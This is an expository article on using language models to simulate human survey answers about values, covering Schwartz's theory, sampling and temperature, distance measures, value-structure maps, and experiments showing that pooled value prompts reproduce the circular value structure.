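# Sampling and aggregating language-model answers across value prompts to match human value profiles

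## Human values, value prompts and simulated populations

Researchers increasingly put survey questions to large language models and treat the answers as though people had given them. This practice has a weakness when the questions are about values, meaning what a person thinks important in life. People disagree about values, but a model asked the same question repeatedly under the same prompt tends to give much the same answer. Several research groups have tried to reproduce human disagreement by prompting one model to answer as each of many different people and pooling the answers.

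One questionnaire item reads "It is important to him to have a good time", and respondents rate how much this person is like themselves on six steps from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". If 300 people answer, their ratings will cover most of the six steps. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, a questionnaire of 57 such items 300 times, with a plain instruction to answer from 1 to 6 without explanation. Unlike the answers of 300 people, the scores either barely varied from run to run or varied incoherently, with the model rating statements of the same value differently within one run.

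### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Comparing a model's values with a population's requires a list of values, and much of this work uses the list by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), written for the European Social Survey, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Importance matters most here because hardly anyone is against safety or kindness, but people differ in what they would give up for them. A person's value profile is the relative importance they give to each value on the list.

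Schwartz derived ten values from what he took to be universal requirements: the needs of individuals as organisms, the demands of coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. In 2012 Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same range of values into nineteen. They had always regarded the values as a continuum, so where they drew the borders was partly a matter of convenience. But finer divisions can show differences that a single score for "security" would hide. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that they cite, people who valued the security of society were much more likely to see immigration as harmful, while how much people valued their own security did not predict this view.

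| Value | Central goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Face (new in 2012) | Keeping one's public image, avoiding humiliation | Face |
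| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Humility (new in 2012) | Recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme | Humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to oneself | Dependability; caring |
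| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The rows follow a circle, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first. Schwartz arranged the values this way because acting on one helps some others and hinders the rest. People who pursue personal success often neglect those who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence, but it is compatible with seeking power. Seeking novelty undermines custom. Neighbouring values therefore share a motive, while values on opposite sides of the circle conflict.

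Two broad dimensions summarise the values. The first contrasts self-enhancement (power and achievement) with self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and the second contrasts openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) with conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

Data can contradict this claim. If it holds, people who rate one value highly should tend to rate its neighbours highly and its opposites low, and a map of those correlations should be roughly circular. Psychologists call this pattern the value structure, and Schwartz reported it from samples in 67 countries. The nineteen-value version also has support in China. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recovered all nineteen values from the answers of 9,590 people there.

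A value structure can only exist where respondents differ, since three hundred copies of the average person would have no correlations to map. Rozen and colleagues had this problem with one model, Gemma 2 27B. When they turned randomness off, its ratings of some values under the plain prompt did not vary.

### The questionnaire, and why researchers subtract a person's average

The item about having a good time comes from the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes what matters to a person, without using the word "value", and respondents rate how much that person is like them. For example, "It is important to him to be rich" measures power. Researchers score the six possible answers from 1 to 6 and average the items that belong to the same value. Versions of the questionnaire include a 40-item form for the ten values and the 57-item form, which has three items for each of the nineteen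 values. The European Social Survey long used 21 items but switched to 20 shorter, gender-neutral ones for its 2025–26 round, as Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*.

Raw scores are hard to compare between people because some call nearly everything important and others rarely leave the middle of the scale. Centring corrects for this by subtracting each person's average rating from their scores. Suppose Anna rates benevolence 6, achievement 5 and power 4, while Ben rates them 4, 3 and 2. Anna's average is 5 and Ben's is 3, so both have centred scores of +1, 0 and −1, reflecting the same priorities. Carla rates the three values 4, 5 and 6. She and Ben both gave benevolence a 4, but it is her lowest value and his highest, so their centred scores for it are −1 and +1. Schwartz considers a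 correction of this kind critical, reasoning that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values and so on their relative importance.

*Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) points out that a person's average rating may not be noise, because someone who rates every value highly may be more guided by values than other people are. In five samples, people's average ratings correlated at 0.98 or higher with the main dimension along which their answers differed, which accounted for 27 to 46 per cent of the variance.

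Centring also changes correlations. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation between power and the personality trait of agreeableness is −0.25 in raw scores and −0.57 in centred ones. Centred scores sum to zero, so a high score on one value forces lower scores elsewhere, and some of the opposition between values comes from the subtraction. Borg and Bardi also find the circle in raw ratings, so centring alone does not produce it. A fair comparison between a model and people therefore has to treat both sets of answers the same way.

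The World Values Survey, the other main source of human answers in this literature, covers religion, family, politics, well-being and moral norms in many countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived two dimensions from its results, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) uses these dimensions to compare models with national populations.

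### Why a model repeats itself

A language model produces text in small pieces, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. When the answer must be a number from 1 to 6, the relevant probabilities are those of the six numbers. Software then picks one number at random according to these probabilities, a process called sampling. Over many samples, the share of answers on each number, called the response distribution, approaches the probabilities. If the model's provider exposes the probabilities, researchers can read them directly instead of sampling.

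A setting called temperature changes how adventurous the draws are. If $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, the software samples from

$$\tilde{p}_k \propto p_k^{1/T}$$

Suppose a model answers "very much like me" with probability 80 per cent, "like me" with 15 and "somewhat like me" with 5, and, for simplicity, never gives the other three options. At a temperature of $T = 1$, these probabilities don't change. At 0.7, a common choice in this literature, they become roughly 90, 8 and 2. At 0, the model always gives the most likely answer, and at 2 the probabilities are about 59, 26 and 15.

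Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied, but it has two drawbacks. In the example, the three options with zero probability stay at zero, so no temperature will produce a respondent who doesn't care at all about having a good time. Flattening the probabilities on an ordered scale also pulls the average towards the middle, as Abels and colleagues stress. Here the average falls from 5.75 to about 5.45 as the temperature goes from 1 to 2, which may take it further from the human average.

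At the usual temperature of 1, current models fall short of human variability by widely differing amounts. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine cognition but does not focus on values, puts the variability of repeated answers at 72 per cent of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 per cent for Gemma 4 and 10 per cent for Claude Opus. Low temperatures reduce variability further. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) submitted the same respondent profile ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or 0.98 on an index of agreement where 1 is perfect, but GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.60 on one of the two questions and 0.77 on the other.

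Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is a leading suspected cause of poor sampling. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared tuned models with their base models. The tuned models were worse at sampling in every model family, and the gap grew with each further stage of training. On more than half of the items in a public-opinion benchmark, the same persona gave the same answer each time.

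*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) offers a mechanism. In a common form of this training, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to favour the winners, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for straying from the starting model. For two competing answers, the ideal end point gives each a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

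where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$ and $p$ is the share of people who prefer it. In practice $1/\beta$ can be 10 or even 100. Suppose the starting model is indifferent and people split 60 to 40. With an exponent of 10, the trained model gives the majority's answer about 98 per cent of the time. The formula has the same shape as the one for temperature, and the training in effect samples public opinion at a very low temperature.

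Majority preferences are probably only part of the explanation. Human raters also tend to favour answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, according to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), and this would narrow the answers even without a majority preference. The same paper finds that some models' answers are instead too varied, depending on the model and the data. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites near-zero variation in GPT-3.5's repeated answers to several social-science questions, but does not take this as proof that preference training narrowed the models it examines.

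*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 answers per scenario and found that tuned models varied less than people did. Base models gave far more invalid answers and were less stable, so switching to them does not easily solve the lack of variation.

### From demographic personas to value prompts

Survey researchers have long held that a person's answer is partly a matter of chance, an average over whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. Some of the spread among 300 people's answers comes from this chance variation, which sampling a model repeatedly under one prompt might imitate. The rest comes from differences between the people, and imitating it requires changing the prompt.

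Two papers from 2023 did much to establish the approach. Argyle and colleagues, in *Out of One, Many*, described each imaginary respondent to the model by demographic traits. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, changed only the name, pairing titles such as Mr. and Ms. with surnames typical of different ethnic groups. The practice is now called silicon sampling. Its basic unit is the simulated respondent, a prompt that is kept fixed across a questionnaire and whose answers count as one person's. For example, in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), each persona description stays the same over 100 survey questions, and the prompt includes up to three of that respondent's earlier answers.

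Age, occupation and surname are indirect indicators of what someone cares about. Two accountants of the same age and sex may disagree about nearly every value on Schwartz's circle. A value prompt states the value directly. Rozen and colleagues told the model to answer as a person who is, for example, "obeying all rules and laws", and Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) used a short description of each of the ten values in *Teaching Values to Machines*.

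A single value prompt simulates only one sort of person, so researchers combine answers from several prompts into a pool called a mixture. Each prompt's share of the pool is its weight, and researchers choose the weights to make the pool resemble a human population. The mixture can stand in for survey respondents, for example to try out a hypothesis before paying for a study with people. It can also help an assistant's answers reflect the range of views in a population.

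## What it means for simulated answers to match human values

Researchers have compared models with people on the average importance of each value, the distribution of responses to each question, how values go together in the same person, and how likely a respondent is to repeat an answer when asked again. A mixture can match a population well on any one of these measures and poorly on the others.

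### The ranking of values

The simplest comparison uses only the order of the values. Rozen and colleagues ranked the nineteen values by their average centred scores. They compared the result with the ranking from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of value $i$, and there are $n$ values and no ties, the correlation is

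$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Many of the tested combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.8.

This test is not very demanding. Most cultures put benevolence near the top and power at the bottom, so a model that gets only this right already has a good correlation. Ranks also discard the size of differences. When GPT-4 answered under a series of surnames at temperature 0, it rated the dominance form of power 2.82 points below its average rating, while people rated it 1.40 points below theirs, but the value ranks nineteenth in both cases. GPT-4 also gave the same centred score, 0.66, to the six values that people rank highest. Because rankings come from averages, they don't measure disagreement, and even one answer repeated 300 times would produce a ranking.

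### The response distribution

Suppose a question has five ordered options, numbered 1 to 5, and 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose them, respectively. A model that always picks option 3 matches the human average of 3, but 60 per cent of people chose an option that the model never picks.

Several measures capture this difference. Let $p_k$ be the share of people who choose option $k$, $q_k$ the simulated share, and $K$ the number of options. Total variation is

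$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

This is the share of answers that would have to move to another option before the two distributions agreed, so here it is 0.6.

Jensen-Shannon distance compares both distributions with their midpoint, $m_k = (p_k+q_k)/2$:

$$\text{JS} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}}$$

The midpoint keeps the result between 0 and 1, whereas the older Kullback-Leibler divergence, on which this measure builds, can become infinite when people use an option that the model never picks. Mean squared error, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$, penalises one large gap more than several small ones with the same total, and it is convenient for fitting weights because ordinary least squares minimises it.

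None of these three depends on the order of the options. That is right for a question about which party someone votes for, but wrong for a scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, is the cheapest way of turning one distribution into the other when each answer costs as much as the number of steps it moves. For ordered options it can be computed from the cumulative shares, $P_k = p_1 + \dots + p_k$ and $Q_k = q_1 + \dots + q_k$:

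$$\text{EMD} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

Dividing by $K-1$, the longest possible move, again gives a number from 0 to 1. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) was an early application of this measure to survey answers. The table compares four simulated distributions with the human distribution above.

| Simulated answers | Mean | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Earth mover's distance | Mean squared error |
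|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle option | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.200 | 0.092 |
| 20 per cent on each option | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.100 | 0.012 |
| Human answers, with 10 per cent moved from option 4 to 5 | 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Human answers, with 10 per cent moved from option 4 to 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.075 | 0.004 |

Only earth mover's distance separates the last two rows. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) prefer this measure in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* because moving people from "like me" to "very much like me" is a smaller error than moving them to the other end of the scale. Their worst result was 0.436, for the Chinese model Qwen3-4B answering as Chinese demographic personas. On a five-point scale, that would mean moving each answer about 1.7 steps on average.

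Earth mover's distance has its own weakness, as it penalizes bland answers only lightly. Always choosing the middle option gives a distance of only 0.2 in the example, because no human answer is more than two steps away. It helps to compare the spread of the answers as well, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) does using their variance.

Papers use different distance measures. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered options and earth mover's distance for ordered ones. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both and their average. It also counts refusals as one more option in the Jensen-Shannon distance, while *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* leaves them out of the scale. A distance of 0.2 may therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

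In practice, models can come close to human averages and still be far from the distribution of human answers. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, had models repeat a 2010 Korean shopping survey in which 52 people said how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under each of twelve promotions. The prompts described each person's demographics and shopping habits, not their values. Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to the human averages, missing them by 0.73 packs, but its earth mover's distance (in packs, without the division by $K-1$) was 1.81. No model got below 1.47, while reusing the pooled human answers for every promotion gave 0.64. The pooled answers had an advantage because they came from the same people and the promotions changed purchases only modestly. Predicting the human average for each promotion every time would have given no error in the averages but a distance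 of 2.67.

### The value structure

A perfect match on every question does not determine which people give which answers. For example, two populations of four people might rate two items from a longer questionnaire, one about caring for the people close to them and one about being rich.

| Respondent | Population A: caring | Population A: rich | Population B: caring | Population B: rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
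| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Each item receives one 2, one 3, one 4 and one 5 in both populations, so the averages are equal and every distance in the previous table would be zero. But the correlation between the two ratings is −1 in population A and +1 in population B. Only population A fits Schwartz's circle, on which benevolence and power conflict. Conversely, adding a point to everyone's rating for being rich in population A changes the average and the distribution but not the correlation.

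To compare whole value structures, researchers calculate the correlation $C_{jk}$ between every pair of values across respondents. Ten values give a 10 × 10 table, which is hard to take in, so they turn it into a map by multidimensional scaling. This gives each value $j$ a position $x_j$ in the plane, with strongly correlated values close together. One common version minimises

$$\sum_{j<k}\left(\lVert x_j - x_k\rVert - \delta_{jk}\right)^2$$

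where $\delta_{jk}$ is a target distance that shrinks as the correlation rises, such as $1 - C_{jk}$. Two dimensions are rarely enough for an exact fit, so the map is an approximation.

Such a map has no natural orientation. A human circle and a simulated one may differ only because one of them is turned by 90 degrees. Procrustes alignment removes such differences by shifting, turning and resizing the simulated map $x^M$ until it lies as close as possible to the human map $x^H$. The leftover error is

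$$d = \min_{s,R,t}\sum_j \left\lVert x^H_j - (sRx^M_j + t)\right\rVert^2$$

where $s$ resizes, $R$ rotates and $t$ shifts the map. With the human map scaled to a standard size, $d$ lies between 0 and 1. Yehudai and colleagues define their similarity score as $1-d$, though their results table labels the scores as correlations with human data, which would be a different quantity.

The prompt that best matches human value rankings may not be the one that best fits the map of values. For Gemini Pro at temperature 0, Rozen and colleagues' published ranks give a Spearman correlation of about 0.84 when the prompt supplies only a surname and about 0.79 when it states a value. However, the value prompt fits the map better, with a leftover error of 0.11 compared with 0.71 for the surname prompt.

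The map also loses most of the information about how strong the correlations are. If all of them are half as strong as in people, the map can show the same circle at a smaller size, and the resizing then removes even that difference. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the entries of the two correlation tables directly. An ordinary correlation between the entries shows whether the same pairs of questions go together, and the root mean squared error also reflects whether they do so equally strongly.

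One study compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer the World Values Survey as ten demographic groups. The first was persona prompts, and the second was OpinionGPT, which further trained a version of the model on Reddit posts from each group. OpinionGPT came closer to the human response distributions for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompts better matched the pattern of correlations between questions, scoring 0.16 against 0.09, but both scores were poor, since two random halves of the human data agreed at 0.999. These correlations are between the averages of ten groups, so they do not show whether any individual's answers are consistent with one another.

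### The stability of each simulated respondent

Simulated answers can also match human correlations just because they are noisy. Answering partly at random weakens the correlations between questions. In the standard psychometric model, two questions with true correlation $r$ and reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$ have an observed correlation of $r\sqrt{R_1R_2}$. If simulated respondents' answers correlate at 0.6 and people's at 0.3, adding noise until both reliabilities fall from 1 to 0.5 brings the simulated correlation down to 0.3. The simulated respondents would then match people on this correlation, but would answer inconsistently when asked the same question again.

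Test-retest reliability exposes this. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, calculate it for each question as

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_r(\mu_r)}{\operatorname{Var}_r(\mu_r) + \operatorname{E}_r(\sigma_r^2)}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the average answer of simulated respondent $r$ over repeated askings and $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of that respondent's own answers. It is the share of all variation that comes from stable differences between respondents. If half of them always answer yes and half always answer no, $R$ is 1. If every respondent tosses a coin, $R$ is 0. The response distribution is 50–50 both times.

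Bang and colleagues divide the result by the correlation between people's answers in two waves of the same survey, ten days apart in one case. Some people change their minds between waves, so this benchmark is a little low. The simulated respondents were given demographic and party profiles and answered American political surveys. Their opinions on unrelated issues were too strongly correlated, and matching their answers to the human totals for each question did not fix this. On one survey the correlations were still 1.5 times the human level for one model and 2.4 times for another. Higher temperatures, more detailed backstories and instructions to be diverse weakened the correlations, but with these changes the Qwen model's reliability was only 33 to 59 per cent of the human level.

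Psychologists distinguish two kinds of stability in values. Rank-order stability means that Jack still values tradition more than Jane does, and within-person stability means that Jack still values tradition more than benevolence. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models the personas of fictional characters or real people and measured both kinds of stability after conversations on unrelated topics such as grammar, jokes and chess. Rank-order stability reached at most 0.50, below the 0.57 found in one study of children between the ages of 10 and 12 and the 0.66 found in another of adults between 20 and 28.

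As the conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, the best model's rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15, while its within-person stability hardly changed. Each persona still looked consistent, but the personas were drifting towards the same value profile.

### What to compare a score with

A total variation of 0.25 is hard to judge on its own. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, provide useful reference points from questions on which models had to reproduce the answers of demographic groups:

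| Source of the answers | Average total variation |
|---|---|
| 30 random draws from the true human distribution | 0.115 |
| People guessing how a group would answer (two of the three question sets) | 0.250 |
| The same share on every option | 0.363 |
| GPT-4's own answer probabilities | 0.550 |
| The most common human answer every time | 0.712 |

GPT-4's probabilities did worse than an even guess, which requires no knowledge of the group at all. They were too concentrated on one or two options, and knowing the most popular answer is of little help if the model then gives it every time. (The best score, 0.226, came from a verbalized distribution, in which the model stated percentages instead of answering.)

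The first row is included because even a perfect simulation has sampling error. For the five-option example above, the expected total variation is about 0.14 with 30 draws and 0.04 with 300, by a standard approximation. Two separate samples of 300 people would differ by about 0.06. A simulation that reaches this human-to-human error matches people as closely as the data can show.

Value structure needs its own reference points. Williams and colleagues shuffled the human averages to remove any links between questions, which gave a correlation of about zero with the real pattern. They used the correlation between the two halves of the human data as the upper limit. Rozen and colleagues report no comparison between two human samples for their maps. An error of 0.11 is clearly better than 0.71, but we can't tell how far it is from the error that two human samples would show.

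Another test is whether a language model improves on ordinary statistics. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and a 68-item questionnaire about work. They scored the answers on a combination of six properties, including response distributions, correlations and the internal consistency of the scales. The best language model scored 0.81. A statistical model fitted to other employees' answers, without a language model, scored 0.82, and the same employees' real answers scored 0.89. Yet a simple classifier could tell the simulated answers from human ones almost perfectly, with a median of 0.99 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

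A single score leaves out information that matters to anyone who uses the simulated data. A researcher who only wants to know which of two values people rank higher can tolerate wrong correlations. But Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that data with correct averages but wrong correlations produce false positives once an analysis adds several items into a scale. A study of how opinions change over time needs stable respondents above all.

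### Which people to compare with

All of these measures need a human reference group, and the choice of group can decide the result. Suppose the answers in one country are split 40, 40, 20, 0 and 0 per cent across a five-point scale, and those in another country are the mirror image. Pooling the two countries equally puts 20 per cent on every option. A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options then has a total variation of zero from the pool, but 0.4 from either country.

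The 49 cultural groups behind the human ranking in Rozen and colleagues are a pool of this kind. The pool suits their question of whether a model reproduces patterns common to most cultures, but a model that matches it may not match any one country. Yehudai and colleagues take their human data on behaviour from separate studies, one with only 46 Israeli business students. Their list of datasets doesn't include a source for the human value map.

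Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė chose Lithuania partly because American surveys make it hard to tell whether a model can simulate a given population or is reproducing the population that wrote much of its training text. The World Values Survey isn't neutral either. It grew out of a European project, and Williams and colleagues caution that its questions carry Western assumptions. No measure of distance between a model's answers and a population's can settle whether an assistant should aim to match any population's distribution.

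## What a single value prompt does to a model's answers

Work on pooling value prompts began with an experiment that Rozen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They compared five kinds of prompt on GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2. Under each kind of prompt, each model answered a questionnaire 300 times at a temperature of 0 and another 300 times at 0.7. Each run covered all 57 items, so it gave scores for all nineteen values and could count as one simulated respondent.

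All five prompts asked the model to rate how much the person in each item "is like you". The plain prompt added nothing else. The names prompt told the model to answer as a person such as Ms. Garcia or Mr. Kim, with 60 combinations of title and surname from each of five ethnic groups. The demographic prompt combined a random age between 18 and 75 with a random gender, occupation and hobby. For the generated-persona prompt, the model first wrote two or three sentences about an imaginary person and then answered as that person. The value prompt, which Rozen and colleagues call a value anchor, ended with "Answer as a person that is" and a phrase such as "being ambitious and successful".

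These phrases came from a different values questionnaire, so that the prompt would state a value without repeating the items that measure it. The published list seems to swap two of the phrases by mistake. It pairs the phrase about money and possessions with the dominance form of power, and the phrase about authority over others with the resources form. These two forms of power are neighbours on the circle, so a mix-up would make little difference.

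The human map and the human ranking of values came from the same 49 cultural groups. The people in these groups, who were 34 years old on average, were not a representative sample, but their ranking correlated at 0.79 with one from the representative samples of the European Social Survey.

The table gives the leftover error after Procrustes alignment with the human map of values, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Lower is better.

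| Model | Plain | Names | Demographic | Generated persona | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
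| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.19 | none / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.17 |

Value prompts had errors between 0.10 and 0.23, compared with 0.42 to 0.92 for the plain prompt. They had a lower error than every other kind of prompt in ten of the twelve combinations of model and temperature. On GPT-4 at temperature 0.7 they tied with generated personas, and on Gemma 2 27B at 0.7 demographic prompts did slightly better. Surnames did almost as well on Gemma 2 9B. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are too small to interpret without repeating the whole experiment, so value prompts have no clear lead over the best alternative on these models. Their advantage is that they worked on every model, whereas surnames gave an error of 0.12 on one model and 0.71 on another.

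Generated personas may succeed partly because of the values they contain. The published example is Emily, a 25-year-old marketing manager who is passionate about her career, loves spending time with friends and family, and is always up for a challenge. This description is close to a value prompt that combines achievement, benevolence and stimulation.

Switching between the two temperature settings changed the error by at most 0.02 with value prompts, but nearly doubled it on Gemma 2 9B with the plain prompt. This makes sense if value-prompted runs differ mainly because their prompts differ, while runs under one plain prompt differ only by chance.

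The value prompt stood out less on the ranking of values. Its rank correlations with the human order ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, and many other combinations of model and prompt matched that. GPT-4 with the plain prompt clearly failed to match the human order. It ranked obeying rules first and caring for close others eighteenth, while people rank them sixteenth and first.

### How one stated value moves the others

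A value prompt mentions one value, but the map depends on the correlations among all nineteen. To see what happens to the other eighteen, Rozen and colleagues arranged each run's scores in the order of the circle, starting from the value in the prompt, and averaged these curves over all nineteen prompts. Each value appears once at every distance from the prompted value, so averaging cancels out the general popularity of benevolence or unpopularity of power and leaves the effect of distance.

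The stated value scored highest. Its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and scores kept falling towards the opposite side. A model told to answer as someone who obeys all rules and laws therefore also rates tradition and security fairly high and stimulation low, although the prompt mentions none of these. For five of the six models, all but Gemma 2 9B, the scores roughly followed a cosine of the distance from the stated value.

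### Why pooling value prompts yields a circle

Rozen and colleagues observe that such a curve will make neighbouring values correlate. A short calculation, which they do not give, shows how far this goes. Let $t_i$ be the position of value $i$ on the circle, as an angle. Suppose that under a prompt for value $a$, the score of value $i$ is

$$s_{ia} = m_i + A\cos(t_i - t_a) + e_{ia}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's usual score for value $i$, $A$ is the strength of the prompt's effect, and $e_{ia}$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If $A$ is 1, the prompt raises the stated value's score by one point, leaves the scores of values a quarter of the way round the circle unchanged, and lowers the opposite value's score by one point.

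Now pool equal numbers of runs from $n$ prompts (at least three), evenly spaced around the circle. The cosines average to zero, so the average score of value $i$ in the pool is just $m_i$. The covariance of two different values is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_a A^2\cos(t_i-t_a)\cos(t_j-t_a) = \frac{A^2}{2}\cos(t_i-t_j)$$

because a product of two cosines splits into two terms, one of which sums to zero over evenly spaced prompts. Each value has a variance of $A^2/2+\sigma^2$. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation:

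$$r_{ij} = \frac{A^2}{A^2+2\sigma^2}\cos(t_i-t_j)$$

Without noise, the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. It is close to 1 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter-circle apart and −1 for opposites. These correlations form an ideal version of Schwartz's circle. Noise shrinks them all by the same factor. With $A=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, for example, the factor is two thirds, so opposites correlate at −0.67. The map remains a circle, so the error score would hardly change.

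The ranking of values comes from their averages, which depend on the usual scores $m_i$ but not on the prompts. The structure comes from the correlations, which depend on the prompts but not on $m_i$. A model can therefore do well on one and badly on the other, and an even pool of value prompts does not correct the model's own leanings. In the value-prompted pools of Rozen and colleagues, all six models rated hedonism, people's ninth-ranked value, lower than people did. The models rated tolerance, the form of universalism that concerns accepting people and ideas one disagrees with, between 0.84 and 1.93 points above their average rating, compared with 0.37 for people.

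Uneven weights bend the circle less than one might expect. By the standard formula for the cosine of a difference,

$$\cos(t_i-t_a) = \cos t_i\cos t_a + \sin t_i\sin t_a$$

so every simulated respondent's scores, apart from $m_i$ and the noise, combine the same two patterns, $\cos t_i$ and $\sin t_i$. The weights determine only how much each pattern varies across the pool and whether the two vary together. In effect they stretch the circle in some direction, and a stretched circle keeps its points in the same order. If at least three prompts have some weight, the noise-free correlations still place the values on a circle in the right order, though no longer evenly spaced.

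Suppose one prompt supplies half the pool and all the prompts share the other half equally. The correlation between the two values 45 degrees on either side of the favoured one rises from 0 to 0.33. But opposite values still correlate at −1, and no value moves more than ten degrees around the map. A society in which half the people prioritise power would therefore have nearly the same map as one in which equally many people prioritise each value.

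A circular map therefore mainly tests the model's response curve, meaning whether the model raises and lowers the right values when a prompt states one of them. It tests the weights only weakly. The similarity scores of Yehudai and colleagues fit this expectation, since their averages across models stay between 79 and 83 per cent under all five weightings.

The response curve could also fail the test. If a prompt raised only the value it states and left the other eighteen unchanged, every pair of values in an even pool would correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06. All values would then be equally far apart and would not form a circle. A prompt therefore has to shift neighbouring values too, but the curve need not be exactly a cosine. Gemma 2 9B's curve did not follow a cosine, yet its errors of 0.10 and 0.11 were among the lowest. If the curve falls with distance from the stated value in the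 same way for every prompt, the correlation between two values depends only on how far apart they are, which is usually enough to produce a circle.

### Names, phrases and full descriptions

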